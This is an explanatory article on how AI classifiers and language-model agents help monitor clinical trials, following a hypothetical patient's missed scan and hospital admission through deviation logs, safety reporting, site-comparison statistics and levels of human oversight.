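# Human oversight of AI classifiers that monitor clinical trials

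## What does monitoring a clinical trial involve, and where does AI enter?

A clinical trial tests a drug or other treatment on volunteers. It follows a protocol, a document that sets out who may join, what treatment they get, and which tests they have and when. Monitoring means checking, while the trial runs, whether the hospitals follow the protocol, whether the data match what happened, and whether the treatment is hurting anyone. Most of this work falls to the sponsor, the company or institution that initiates the trial and is responsible for it. Sponsors have begun to hand part of it to AI classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. An AI monitor is a classifier plus the workflow that turns its outputs into flags, which mark a record, participant or hospital for trial staff to review.

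Good Clinical Practice is the international standard for running trials. It is published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, and the current version is E6(R3). The text in force at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is its *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The principles and first annex took effect in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released its own final version in September 2025, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026).

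### A missed scan

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is 61 and has lung cancer. She joins a 40-hospital trial that compares a new tablet with a placebo, both added to standard chemotherapy. Neither she nor her doctors know which she is taking. She has a CT scan every eight weeks so that doctors can measure her tumours.

Each hospital is a site, where an investigator, here a cancer specialist, is responsible for the conduct of the trial and for the participants. Site staff such as research nurses and a coordinator do much of the daily work. Ruth's third scan is due on 3 March, with a week's leeway on either side, but she has a heavy cold and cancels. The coordinator rebooks her for 24 March, two weeks after the window closes on 10 March, and types "unwell, CT rebooked" into her notes.

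The trial now has a protocol deviation, which is any departure from the design or procedures in the protocol. *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations* (Zou, Popko and Gaudio, 2025), a study at the drug company Roche, quotes this definition from a companion ICH document. "Tumour assessment missed" is one of the standard entries in Roche's deviation records. The definition is so broad that a blood sample taken an hour late would also meet it.

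Sponsors single out important deviations, which EMA's text defines as those that may significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the trial's data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. The sponsor sets the criteria for each trial, and the same missed scan can be important in one trial and routine in another. *Protocol Deviations* (Shah, 2026) notes that regulators historically gave little clarity on how to classify deviations. FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) tries to clarify this, but it was still a draft in August 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns of “important” clinical trial protocol deviations*, the draft's examples include missing safety laboratory values and incorrectly performed assessments of an efficacy endpoint (an outcome used to judge whether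 the treatment works).

Ruth's scan is similar to that last example. The main outcome of her trial is the time until a participant's cancer grows or the participant dies. If her tumours grew in February and the next scan is in late March, the recorded date of growth will be weeks too late. Her sponsor counts the scan as an important deviation.

The coordinator knows about the missed scan on 3 March and the investigator soon after. Under the guideline, the investigator should document every deviation, and for the important ones explain what happened and try to prevent a repeat. The sponsor has hired a contract research organisation (CRO), a company that carries out trial tasks for sponsors, but remains ultimately responsible. The CRO's site monitor visits Ruth's hospital every couple of months and is next due on 14 April. Unless somebody looks at the trial database before then, the sponsor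 won't learn of the missed scan until that visit, six weeks after the coordinator did.

The ethics committee, an independent body that approved the protocol before anyone joined and reviews the trial at intervals, may not receive a separate report of it. Prompt reports to the committee cover more serious matters, such as a deviation that an investigator made to remove an immediate hazard.

### A hospital admission

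On 19 March a hospital in another town admits Ruth, who is short of breath. The doctors find that her lungs are inflamed and give her oxygen. They aren't involved in the trial, and the trial staff don't learn of her admission until her husband rings the coordinator on 23 March.

Ruth has had an adverse event, which is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. Her cold was also an adverse event. This one is serious because it meets one of the regulatory criteria. EMA's text lists death, danger to life, admission to hospital or a longer stay there, persistent or significant disability, and birth defects, and adds that other medically important events should generally count. The investigator should report a serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately on becoming aware of it, which here means on 23 March, not 19 March. A protocol can exempt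 some events from immediate reporting, such as deaths when death is one of the outcomes the trial measures.

The report goes to the medical monitor, a doctor who works for the sponsor or the CRO and reviews safety across all the sites. The investigator and the medical monitor must settle four questions between them, which people outside the field often confuse with one another.

- Seriousness concerns the outcome of the event. Ruth went into hospital, so hers is serious.
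- Severity concerns its intensity. A severe migraine that passes at home is not serious in the regulatory sense, and a mild heart attack is. E6(R3) has no definition of severity; cancer trials usually grade it from 1 (mild) to 5 (death).
- Causality is the question whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. The investigator gives a first assessment with the report. In Ruth's case the chemotherapy or an infection following her cold could also explain the inflammation.
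- Expectedness is a comparison with a document. The sponsor keeps a list of the reactions already expected for the drug, the reference safety information, and a reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity does not fit that list. A doctor's surprise, or lack of it, has no bearing.

Suppose the list for Ruth's tablet includes mild lung inflammation. Hers was severe enough to need oxygen, so it is unexpected. If there is also a reasonable possibility that the tablet caused it, she has had a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR). The sponsor then reports it to regulators on an expedited timetable, and investigators and ethics committees also learn of it. If she had been admitted with inflammation as mild as the listed kind, the reaction would still have been serious and suspected, but it would have been expected and therefore not a SUSAR.

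A single case may be due to chance. If two more participants at other sites are hospitalized with lung inflammation, each investigator knows of one case and only the medical monitor has seen all three. Together, the cases may be a safety signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed risk from the treatment that warrants investigation. The definition in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a drug safety report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), also covers a new aspect of a known risk, which would include lung inflammation that turns out worse than the list suggests.

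Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group independent of the sponsor that periodically reviews the data collected so far and can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The committee may see separate results for the tablet and placebo groups, which the sponsor's team normally does not see.

The missed scan and the admission may be connected, because a CT scan on 3 March might have shown that the lungs were already inflamed. But the missed scan is recorded in a deviation log and the admission in a safety database, and different people manage the two. Zou and colleagues describe a similar split at Roche, where several departments reviewed the handling of disease progression separately and at different times, so each could overlook something another would have recognised as important.

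### From every record to the riskiest ones

Site monitors traditionally visited the hospital and compared participants' original records (the source, such as medical notes, laboratory results and scan reports) with what the site had entered in the trial database, often line by line. This catches typing errors, but it is a slow way to find a missed scan and a poor way to find patterns across hospitals, because a monitor at one hospital cannot see the records at the other 39 in the trial.

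ICH added risk-based monitoring to its E6 guideline in 2016. The CRC Toolkit, a trade blog, describes that revision as extra text on a structure designed for paper records and on-site visits. The later rewrite, E6(R3), had broader aims. One was to strengthen a proportionate, risk-based approach, according to the UK medicines regulator, which took part in the drafting (MHRA, 2023).

Under EMA's text, the sponsor identifies in advance the factors critical to the trial's quality and matches the extent and type of monitoring to the risks. Monitors still compare the data with the source records, but they may check only a sample, and may enlarge it at a site whose data look weak. Site monitoring can be remote. Sponsors can also use centralised monitoring, in which qualified people such as the medical monitor, a data scientist or a statistician evaluate the accumulated data. Centralised monitoring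 can reduce the number of site visits, direct them to particular sites, or be used on its own.

The guideline also lists what monitors should look for in the data, including missing or inconsistent entries, outliers, protocol deviations and an unexpected lack of variability. For example, if every participant at a site has a blood pressure of 120/80 at every visit, the most likely explanation is that nobody measured it. Where relevant, sponsors should set acceptable ranges for the trial as a whole. Ruth's sponsor might decide that if more than 5% of scans are missing, someone must check for a systemic cause.

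In Ruth's trial, a central monitor who opens the database on 11 March, almost five weeks before the site visit, finds that the form for Ruth's third scan is empty. The monitor may also find that Ruth's hospital has missed nine of its last 60 scans, while other sites have missed one or two, and send the site monitor early. She can't see any data that the site hasn't entered yet.

None of this requires AI. A rule that compares two dates will catch an empty form, and a simple count will rank the sites. Classifiers are useful where the evidence is in free text, or is spread across so many fields that nobody can write a rule in advance. A person can easily interpret a note such as "Unwell, CT rebooked", but a trial may produce tens of thousands of such notes, in several languages.

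### Score, threshold, flag

A classifier takes a record as input and, in the most common design, converts its text into numbers, combines them using weights fitted to earlier examples, and produces a score. For the coordinator's note, the score might be 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means an important deviation is more likely. Someone at the sponsor has set a threshold, say 0.5, and any record that scores above it gets a flag. Nobody looks at a record that scores below the threshold unless the sponsor has arranged some other check.

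Large language models can do the same job from written instructions, and they may return a category with no score. Zou and colleagues had their model sort deviation records as related to disease progression, possibly related, or unrelated. The "possibly related" category was meant for uncertain cases that people would review.

To measure how well a classifier works, experts label a set of records and settle their disagreements, and the agreed labels become the reference standard. Suppose experts label 1,000 records from Ruth's trial and find 50 important deviations. The classifier's flags might then divide as follows (the counts are invented).

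| | Important deviation | No important deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged records that are true cases (40 of 90, or 44%). Specificity is the share of records without a true case that the classifier leaves unflagged (900 of 950, or 95%).

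More than half of the flags are false, even with a specificity of 95%. Records with nothing wrong outnumber the true cases by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them still produces a lot of flags. Accuracy is even more misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 950 of the 1,000 records correctly and find no deviations. CIOMS includes a similar warning in its glossary entry on class imbalance.

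Changing the threshold improves some measures and worsens others. Lowering it to 0.3 might lead the classifier to flag 250 records, 48 of them true deviations. Recall would rise to 96%, while precision would fall to 19% and specificity to 79%. Staff would have 160 more flags to read and would find eight more deviations. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed deviation would be, and missing an unreported lung inflammation is presumably more serious than missing a late blood sample.

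Zou and colleagues faced the same trade-off between recall and precision when wording their instructions, and they prioritized recall. The version they preferred found 85% of the relevant deviations, and about half of its flags were correct. Another version's flags were correct 74% of the time, but it found only about a third of the relevant deviations.

### Where an AI monitor could act

There are at least five points on Ruth's path where an AI monitor could raise a flag.

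| When | Input | Possible flag | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, after the scan window closes | Visit dates and the coordinator's note | Missed tumour assessment | Central monitor |
| Once the site has logged the deviation | The description in the deviation log | Possible important deviation | Sponsor's quality staff |
| 19 to 23 March, before the site hears | Ruth's entries in a symptom app, or data from a wearable sensor | Possible unreported adverse event | Investigator |
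| From 23 March | The investigator's account of the admission | Possible serious adverse event, or details missing from the report | Medical monitor |
| The following weeks | Lung problems at all 40 sites | Possible safety signal | Medical monitor |

The first two rows are different tasks. The Roche classifier belongs in the second because it sorted deviations that staff had already logged. It could not have found a missing scan that nobody had recorded as missing. The third row depends on data that reach the trial without passing through site staff. If Ruth has no app or sensor, no AI monitor can detect what happened on those four days, however good its recall.

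### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Each row of that table ends with a person, whose role can vary widely. The CIOMS report covers drug safety in general and gives clinical trial cases as an example of a high-risk context. It describes human oversight using three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it.

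CIOMS's May 2025 draft, as quoted in Eglovitch (2025), *International group proposes best practices for AI in pharmacovigilance*, distinguished "in the loop" from "on the loop" more plainly, in a way that is easier to apply to a single record. A person in the loop makes the decision together with the machine, while a person on the loop checks a decision or result that the machine produced by itself.

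If the central monitor reads the coordinator's flagged note, opens the scan form and decides whether this is an important deviation, she is in the loop. If the AI monitor on its own files the note as unimportant and she checks a sample of those filings every Friday, she is on the loop. The trial's director, who has allowed the AI monitor to sort deviations but not safety reports, is in command.

CIOMS acknowledges that sources draw the boundaries between types of human oversight differently. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), people and language models categorised 15 registered trials, most of them trials of AI products. Human on the loop was among the categories on which they agreed least.

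One AI monitor can also combine two arrangements. In the table of counts, somebody reads all 90 flagged records, so a person is in the loop for those. The other 910 records include the ten deviations that the classifier missed. If the sponsor checks a sample of these 910, a person is on the loop for them, but otherwise no person oversees them. CIOMS thinks a sponsor should justify this lack of oversight with a risk assessment, at least in any major or supporting safety process.

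CIOMS suggests that organisations begin with a high proportion of human review and reduce it gradually as long as measured performance does not decline. They can also increase review. If an algorithm that looks for seriousness criteria begins to miss them, for example, staff can review every case it has classed as non-serious until they have understood and resolved the fault.

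## How does AI find and sort protocol deviations?

Software can help with protocol deviations in three ways. It can search trial data for deviations that nobody has recorded, such as Ruth's missed scan before the coordinator logs it. It can sort recorded deviations by type or importance. And it can compare hospitals to find those that record suspiciously few deviations or unusually many.

Several groups have published tests of classifiers that sort recorded deviations. The drug company Merck has compared almost 40,000 sites, but hasn't published how many of the sites it flagged had a real problem. Hardly anyone has published measured results for finding unrecorded deviations, though this is probably what most people imagine an AI monitor does.

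Applied Clinical Trials' *Quantifying Protocol Deviation Experience by Clinical Phase* reports that Phase III trials, the large late-stage ones, had an average of 119 deviations each, involving about a third of participants, though the numbers varied greatly between trials. One person can read 119 records in a day or so. But sorting becomes a problem for a company that runs hundreds of trials and wants to know whether the same problem is occurring in many of them.

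### Sorting recorded deviations

A deviation record usually has a category chosen from a menu and a free-text description. The categories are hard to compare across trials. Zou and colleagues found that the subcategories at Roche varied a lot between studies despite efforts to standardise them, and that sites differed in language, training and documentation habits. There is no official scheme either, since FDA acknowledges in its draft guidance that its regulations neither define nor classify protocol deviations. A program that sorts deviations therefore has to work from the descriptions.

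Richard and Reddy's *Text Classification for Clinical Trial Operations* (2021) was an early attempt to sort deviations with AI. According to Zou and colleagues, Richard and Reddy trained classifiers on about 60,000 hand-labelled deviations. Their method turned each description into a list of word weights. A word's weight is higher if it appears often in that description and lower if it appears in most of the others, so "consent" gets a high weight and "patient" a low one. A support vector machine then sorted the descriptions, according to AL-Smadi's *Automated Detection of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trial Narratives* (2026). This algorithm looks for the boundary that best separates the labelled groups.

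Word weights take little computation, but in their simplest form they ignore word order, so "scan done, consent missing" and "consent done, scan missing" get the same weights. Labelling records takes much more time. Roche's two reviewers later needed about one and a half working days between them for 309 records, and at that pace 60,000 records would take around 290 working days. A company that wanted a new category would have to label examples of it and train the classifier again.

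Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid the labelling and training. They gave a prompt (written instructions) with one deviation record at a time to Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. The model had to label each record as related to disease progression (whether and when a participant's cancer had grown), "maybe" or unrelated, and explain its answer.

The 309 test records came from 16 Roche trials in solid tumours. Roughly 210 were a random sample, and the rest contained keywords related to "progression". Two senior quality leads labelled every record independently and then settled their differences. They judged 44 records relevant, 60 "maybe" and 205 unrelated. Zou and colleagues counted the "maybe" records as true cases, bringing the total to 104, or 34% of the records. (Their discussion gives 11%, which doesn't match their table.) Without the keyword search, the share of true cases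 would presumably be lower in an ordinary deviation log, and precision would fall with it.

The experts wouldn't commit to a firm yes on more than half of these true cases. The two experts also disagreed with each other on 20% of records before they reconciled their labels, and reviewers were inconsistent with their own judgements 5–10% of the time. The model's labels differed from the final labels on about 30% of records. Some of those differences are surely model errors, but a third expert would also have disagreed with some of the final labels.

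### Choosing between recall and precision with a prompt

Zou and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt, each at nine combinations of two settings that control how random the model's answers are. The table gives the best result for each version. The last two columns are approximate figures calculated from the percentages.

| Prompt | What it contained | Recall | Precision | Records flagged | True cases missed |
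|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Background on the task, longer criteria, definitions of the record's fields, examples | 34% | 74% | 47 | 68 |
| Version 2 | Short criteria, an instruction to rely on explicit facts, no examples | 85% | 49% | 178 | 15 |
| Version 3 | Background, field definitions, examples, headings | 72% | 52% | 141 | 29 |

They chose version 2, arguing that deviations affecting disease progression are rare but can seriously damage a trial, so missing one is worse than reading a false flag. The choice looks right for that purpose, but version 2 saves less work than one might expect from its recall. It flagged 178 of the 309 records. A reviewer who read all 309 would have found every true case, at a precision of 34%. With version 2, the reviewer would read about 130 fewer records but miss 15 true cases.

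Version 1 of the prompt gave about 80 wrong answers in total and version 2 about 105, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked version 1. That would have been the wrong choice, because version 1 missed two thirds of what Roche was looking for.

The prompt's wording affected recall far more than the randomness settings did. Recall differed by about 50 points between versions 1 and 2, while the settings changed it by at most six points within any version. The experiment can't show which part of the wording mattered, because the versions differ in several ways at once. Zou and colleagues credit the examples in version 1 for its precision, and suspect that too much context hurt versions 1 and 3. But version 3 also had examples, and its recall was twice as high as version 1's. Version 2 included an instruction to make no assumptions, which might be expected to make the model cautious,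 but the model flagged the most records with that version.

A practical drawback of prompts is that a sponsor who rewrites one has to run the test again to find out whether recall fell, whereas lowering a classifier's threshold never reduces recall.

Roche tried to help reviewers dismiss the false flags quickly. It put the model's labels in a dashboard alongside the investigator's tumour assessments, adverse event reports and dosing records, with a timeline for each participant. If the model flags a note about a delayed scan, the reviewer can see at once whether the scan took place later and what it showed. Zou and colleagues did not measure how much time this saved.

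Llama 2 is more than three years old and several generations behind, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of Roche's test with a current model. The closest newer result comes from outside trial monitoring. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used three later OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) to compare the outcomes that trials had registered in advance with those they eventually posted. Recall for changed outcomes was 97% and precision was 95%, at a cost of between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. That task is probably easier, because the model is given both lists and experts are less likely to disagree about whether an outcome has disappeared. A current model would very likely beat Llama 2 on Roche's records, but it is hard to guess by how much, because the experts disagreed on a fifth of them.

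### A hospital's own classifier

Hospitals can also sort deviations across trials from many sponsors. *Real-Time, Risk-Based Clinical Trial Quality Management in China* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at a Beijing cancer hospital. The hospital's quality-control staff inspect each trial at least three times and write a report, typically about 6,000 words long. The system's classifier splits the report into separate findings and files each under one of many topics, including protocol deviations, safety reporting and handling of biological samples.

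The system then counts the findings in each report. To set warning thresholds, Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,380 reports from 2019 to 2022 into two clusters by their pattern of findings, and experienced staff identified one cluster as high-risk. The team used the lowest counts in that cluster to set 189 thresholds for different combinations of topic, severity and stage of the trial. For example, an early report triggers a warning if it has more than three major findings about the recording of source data. When the team applied the thresholds to 211 reports from 2023, 42 (20%) triggered a warning.

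Jiang and colleagues give the classifier's precision and recall only as "above 0.95", with no breakdown by topic or severity. Since only 2.3% of the findings were critical, the classifier could do badly on those and still score above 0.95 overall. Jiang and colleagues also don't report whether the trials behind the 42 reports had worse problems than those behind the other 169. The "real-time" warnings appear once staff have filed a report, and a trial may go six months without a report between the early and final inspections.

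The counts seem to have been useful for finding causes. A third of the procedural findings at the end of trials came from participants who missed safety visits after leaving the hospital. When staff asked, they learned that many of these participants lived far from Beijing, so the hospital proposed letting them attend a trial centre near home.

### Comparing sites

A site with very few recorded deviations may be excellent, or its staff may not be writing them down. To find out which, sponsors first need to establish that the number is too low to be luck. Merck does this with simaerep, an open-source statistical program that doesn't use machine learning. The program was originally meant to find sites that report too few adverse events. In *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting*, Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues (2024) tested it for that purpose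 at three drug companies. In *Protocol deviation outlier estimation combined with generative AI*, Spyroglou, Řeháková and colleagues (2026) adapted it to deviations.

An invented trial has 40 sites with ten participants each, and every participant has made ten visits. Of the participants, 40% have no recorded deviations, 30% have one, 20% have two and 10% have three. The average is one per participant, so a typical site has recorded about ten. One site, Hillside, has recorded only one. The method has six steps.

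1. Calculate Hillside's rate, which is one deviation in 100 visits.
2. Replace each of Hillside's ten participants with a random participant from anywhere in the trial who has made the same number of visits.
3. Calculate the rate for these ten stand-ins. They might have nine deviations between them, or nine in 100 visits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 imaginary Hillsides. Most will have between six and 14 deviations.
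5. Count how many of the 1,000 have as few deviations as the real Hillside. Here about one does, so the probability of such a low count by luck is roughly 0.001. (To find sites with too many deviations, count the imaginary sites with as many or more.)
6. Correct for the number of sites. Among 40 sites one has to be the lowest, so a low probability is less surprising than it looks. The correction that Merck uses, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, would multiply Hillside's probability by 40 if no other site stood out. The result is 0.04, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, and Hillside gets a flag as a possible under-reporter.

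If Hillside had recorded two deviations instead of one, about four of the 1,000 imaginary sites would have matched it. The corrected probability would be 0.16, and the program would not flag the site. Small sites are even harder to catch. A site with five participants and no recorded deviations has a probability of about 0.01 before correction and 0.4 after it, so the program would not flag it even if its staff ignored every deviation. Merck leaves out sites with one participant and trials with three or fewer sites, and has people review them instead.

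Reshuffling real participants avoids the need to assume a formula for how deviations are distributed. *Good Statistical Monitoring* describes another open-source tool that instead uses a normal approximation, with an adjustment for extra variation between sites.

Nobody has published a test of simaerep on sites known to be hiding deviations. The closest evidence is on adverse events. Koneswarakantha and colleagues report that, in simulations based on Roche's ongoing trials, the program detected about half of the sites that left out 50% of their events and about a fifth of those that left out 25%. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of honest sites. Detection was much better in trials with many events per site, and the same is probably true for deviations.

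### What Merck found

Spyroglou and colleagues applied the method to 578 trials with 39,936 sites. After the correction, it flagged about 9% of sites as possible under-reporters and 20% as having unusually high rates. Together, these groups include about 11,600 sites, or about 20 of the 69 sites in an average trial. Auditors are supposed to use the flags to decide where to look first, and a list of nearly three in ten sites is long for that purpose.

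If the method's assumptions hold, the correction aims to keep chance findings to about 5% of these flags. But the method treats participants with the same number of visits as interchangeable between sites, and they may not be. A hospital with frailer patients will have more missed visits, even if its staff are careful. Spyroglou and colleagues found that certain countries had consistent patterns of particular deviations, so some sites may be flagged because their country differs from the rest of the trial. A high rate can also come from either sloppy conduct or unusually honest record-keeping. Merck therefore treats a flag as a reason to investigate and leaves the conclusion to auditors.

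Merck added a language model to show what a site's protocol deviations are about. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the deviation descriptions trial by trial and proposed 6,284 topics in total. A second model turned the topics into numbers so that software could merge similar ones, which left 358. Merck's experts had asked for a broad list so that it would cover everything clinically relevant. They then merged, split and renamed the topics until they had 47 in 15 categories.

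An auditor can then see, for instance, that a site with a high deviation rate has mostly had trouble with informed consent, and arrange consent training there. If the same topic dominates at every site, the protocol itself may be the problem.

To check the sorting, Spyroglou and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, review 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions, and it accepted the assigned topic for 887. A clinical expert checked GPT-5.2's output, but the study had no reference set labelled by people, and agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts. About 35% of the errors were deviations that fitted more than one category, and another 25% had abbreviated or unclear descriptions. Performance was inconsistent on types that make up less than 1% of deviations, which is a concern if some of those types are dangerous.

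Spyroglou and colleagues say the system improved compliance and revealed patterns that routine monitoring had missed. They give no figures for either claim and withhold specific cases because the trial data are confidential. The most informative figure would be the share of the roughly 3,600 suspected under-reporters where auditors later found unrecorded deviations.

### Searching for deviations nobody recorded

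Before a program can search for unrecorded deviations, someone has to turn the protocol's rules into structured data, including the permitted window and required tests for each visit. Protocols are long documents written for people, with schedules in tables that can run over several pages and exceptions in footnotes.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested software for this step from their company, Banting Health AI. The software splits the protocol into passages, retrieves those relevant to each question and gives only these to a language model. On 23 public protocols, it extracted 87.8% of the information correctly, compared with 62.6% for language models that received the whole document. In an experiment with 13 trial coordinators, those using it finished their tasks at least 40% faster. The remaining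 errors, about one in eight, still matter a good deal, because if the software gets a visit window wrong, every participant in the trial will be checked against the wrong dates.

Software can find some unrecorded deviations with only arithmetic once the rules are in place. Roche's dashboard, for example, applied RECIST 1.1, the standard rules for deciding from scans whether a tumour has grown. It listed participants whose measurements met the definition of progression but whose investigator had not diagnosed it within a month. Zou and colleagues don't report how many of these cases were real.

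ZenML's *Deploying Agentic AI for Clinical Trial Protocol Deviation Monitoring* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of a full search, summarising the experience of the company Bayezian. Bayezian used several agents, which are language model programs, and each checked one kind of rule, such as visit timing, medication or eligibility. A classifier identified each incoming document and sent it to the right agents, which looked up the relevant part of the protocol and passed possible deviations to people.

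In one case, an agent reported that a laboratory test due on day 14 was missing. The participant had taken the test on day 13, and the protocol allowed two days either side. The system had stored the two-day window correctly, but the text the agent received for the check did not include it. Some deviations also got lost when one agent handed its results to the next. Bayezian responded by giving the agents shared notes on rules and exceptions, and by tracking what happened to each alert.

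Bayezian also had clinical reviewers mark the deviations in a set of patient records, and calculated the system's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its results with theirs. ZenML's account is good evidence of how such a system can go wrong, but it omits both figures, so readers can't tell from it how often the system is right.

Another commercial report, Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026), covers an analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development that used a monitoring agent from the software company Medable. Tufts estimated that AI agents could shorten cancer drug development by about ten weeks and cut direct costs by up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials. An agent could achieve these savings and still miss important deviations.

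### A benchmark that measures something else

The Clinical Trials Dosing Errors Benchmark (CT-DEB'26), a public benchmark from 2026, has 42,112 entries. AL-Smadi, who entered its competition, describes them as accounts of patients' visits in which a program must detect dosing errors. If that were so, the benchmark would fill the gap with a large test of the same search that Bayezian attempted.

In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Each entry is a whole trial. The inputs are facts known before the trial starts, such as its design, planned size, locations and a description of the treatment. The label comes from the table of adverse events posted after the trial. Clinical pharmacologists picked out the terms that refer to dosing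 errors, and Hêche and colleagues calculated the share of participants who had one. A trial is labelled positive if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is above 0.01%.

Hêche and colleagues describe the 4.6% of trials labelled positive as having an unusually high rate of dosing errors. But the threshold is so low that one reported error is enough in any trial with fewer than about 1,700 participants, and the average trial in the dataset has 264. For most trials, then, a positive label means that the registry lists at least one dosing error. The organisers' call for participation (2025) similarly describes the label as the occurrence of dosing errors. A trial whose staff never reported their errors counts as negative, a weakness that Hêche and colleagues acknowledge.

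Their best model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.862, meaning that it scores a random positive trial higher than a random negative one 86% of the time. AL-Smadi's model reached 0.873. Positive trials are rare, however, and despite its high AUC, AL-Smadi's model found only 81 of the 310 positive trials in the test set (26%) at the threshold AL-Smadi chose. Of the trials it flagged, 34% were positive. With a lower threshold, it found 60% of the positive trials, but the share of flagged trials that were positive fell to 21%.

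These figures suggest that some trials are predictably more prone to reported dosing errors than others, but they don't measure how well software can spot a wrong dose in a participant's records. Hêche and colleagues sorted the test trials into four risk groups, and 19% of trials in the highest group were positive, compared with 0.6% in the lowest. Larger trials have more chances to report an error, but the groups ranked in the same order among trials of similar size. Hêche and colleagues propose using the predictions at the planning stage, when a sponsor can still simplify a dosing schedule or add checks.

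## How does AI detect harm to trial participants?

Detecting a safety signal from doctors' notes takes five steps. A person or a program has to find a possible adverse event in the text, give it a standard name, judge whether it is serious, judge whether the treatment may have caused it, and compare how often it happens with how often it would happen without the treatment. Language models can help with the first four steps. The last step relies on counting and statistics, which often can't give a clear answer in a small trial, however good the models are.

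In one of the most detailed tests inside a trial, a specialised language model read transcripts of follow-up calls from a Chinese heart trial. It found all the deaths and about nine in ten of the hospital admissions that people mentioned. The test covered only the first step, finding the events that people report. The FDA's "real-time" trials have had much more publicity, but nobody seems to have published how many adverse events their software finds or misses.

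### From a note to a safety signal

Suppose the hospital that treated Ruth writes in its discharge letter: "Admitted with breathlessness. CT: ground-glass change in both lungs, no clot. Oxygen and steroids. ?drug, ?viral." An AI monitor that can read the letter must first extract the event. It should record the lung inflammation but not the clot, which the doctors looked for and didn't find. It also needs the date, because such letters often list illnesses from years ago. Older programs search for words on a list and check for a nearby "no". Developers of newer programs give a language model written instructions, as Roche did for deviations, or train it further on labelled examples. If the program misses the inflammation, later steps can't recover it, because they use only the extracted events.

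Next, the trial codes Ruth's case by matching it to an entry in MedDRA, a medical dictionary that ICH developed for drug regulation. MedDRA has more than 80,000 entries at its most detailed level. The one that fits Ruth is "pneumonitis", a word her letter doesn't contain. Coding software typically ranks the entries by how closely they match the text, and a human coder accepts or changes the suggestion. Small inconsistencies in coding can hide a pattern. If Ruth's case is coded as "pneumonitis", the second participant's as "interstitial lung disease" and the third's as "pneumonia", three cases of the same problem look like three different problems. MedDRA has ready-made groups of related terms to prevent this, but the group for lung inflammation would probably miss the case coded as ordinary pneumonia.

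Judging whether an event is serious is often the easiest step. If the record has an admission date, a simple rule is enough. In free text, a classifier looks for evidence of the regulatory criteria for seriousness, and it can misclassify cases such as a night in the emergency department or a planned admission for chemotherapy. If it labels a serious event non-serious, the event may wait weeks for a routine review instead of being reported to the medical monitor immediately.

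A language model can collect the evidence for and against a drug having caused a harm. Some programs also calculate a score, for example with the Naranjo scale, a 1981 checklist of ten questions about a suspected drug reaction. Ruth gets one point because the tablet has caused lung inflammation before, two because hers began after she started treatment, and one because a scan confirmed it. She loses a point because chemotherapy or a virus could also explain it. Her total of three means the tablet is a "possible" cause. She would get the same score if she were taking the placebo, because nobody on the trial team knows which she is taking. A doctor has to judge whether the tablet caused the inflammation, though a model can propose an answer.

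Drugs that turn the immune system against cancer make it harder to extract harms from clinical notes and judge whether the drug caused them. These drugs can inflame almost any organ, sometimes months after the last dose, and the inflammation may look like an infection or a growing tumour. Diarrhoea recorded in a note, for instance, could come from a stomach bug or from dangerous bowel inflammation.

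The final comparison doesn't need a language model. A data monitoring committee can compare the tablet and placebo groups, but the sponsor's team has to compare the overall rate with the rate it expected from earlier trials.

Errors add up across the steps. If extraction, coding and seriousness assessment are each correct for 90% of true events, and the errors are independent, only about 73 of 100 serious events reach the comparison with the right label. The real loss may be smaller, because a badly written note is likely to cause errors at every step, and an event can be lost only once. False alarms are less of a problem early in the chain because a reviewer can still remove them later, so it makes sense to set the extraction step for high recall.

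No program can extract an event that nobody wrote down. Simulations suggest that simaerep, a program that compares trial sites, can pick out some of the hospitals that under-report events, but it can't identify which events are missing.

### Follow-up calls in a Chinese heart trial

Trial staff often phone participants months after treatment to ask what has happened to them. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could sort the answers. The calls came from China CT-FFR Study 3, a randomised trial of 5,410 people with suspected coronary artery disease. The trial compared two ways of assessing the heart's arteries, but staff on a drug trial might ask the same follow-up questions.

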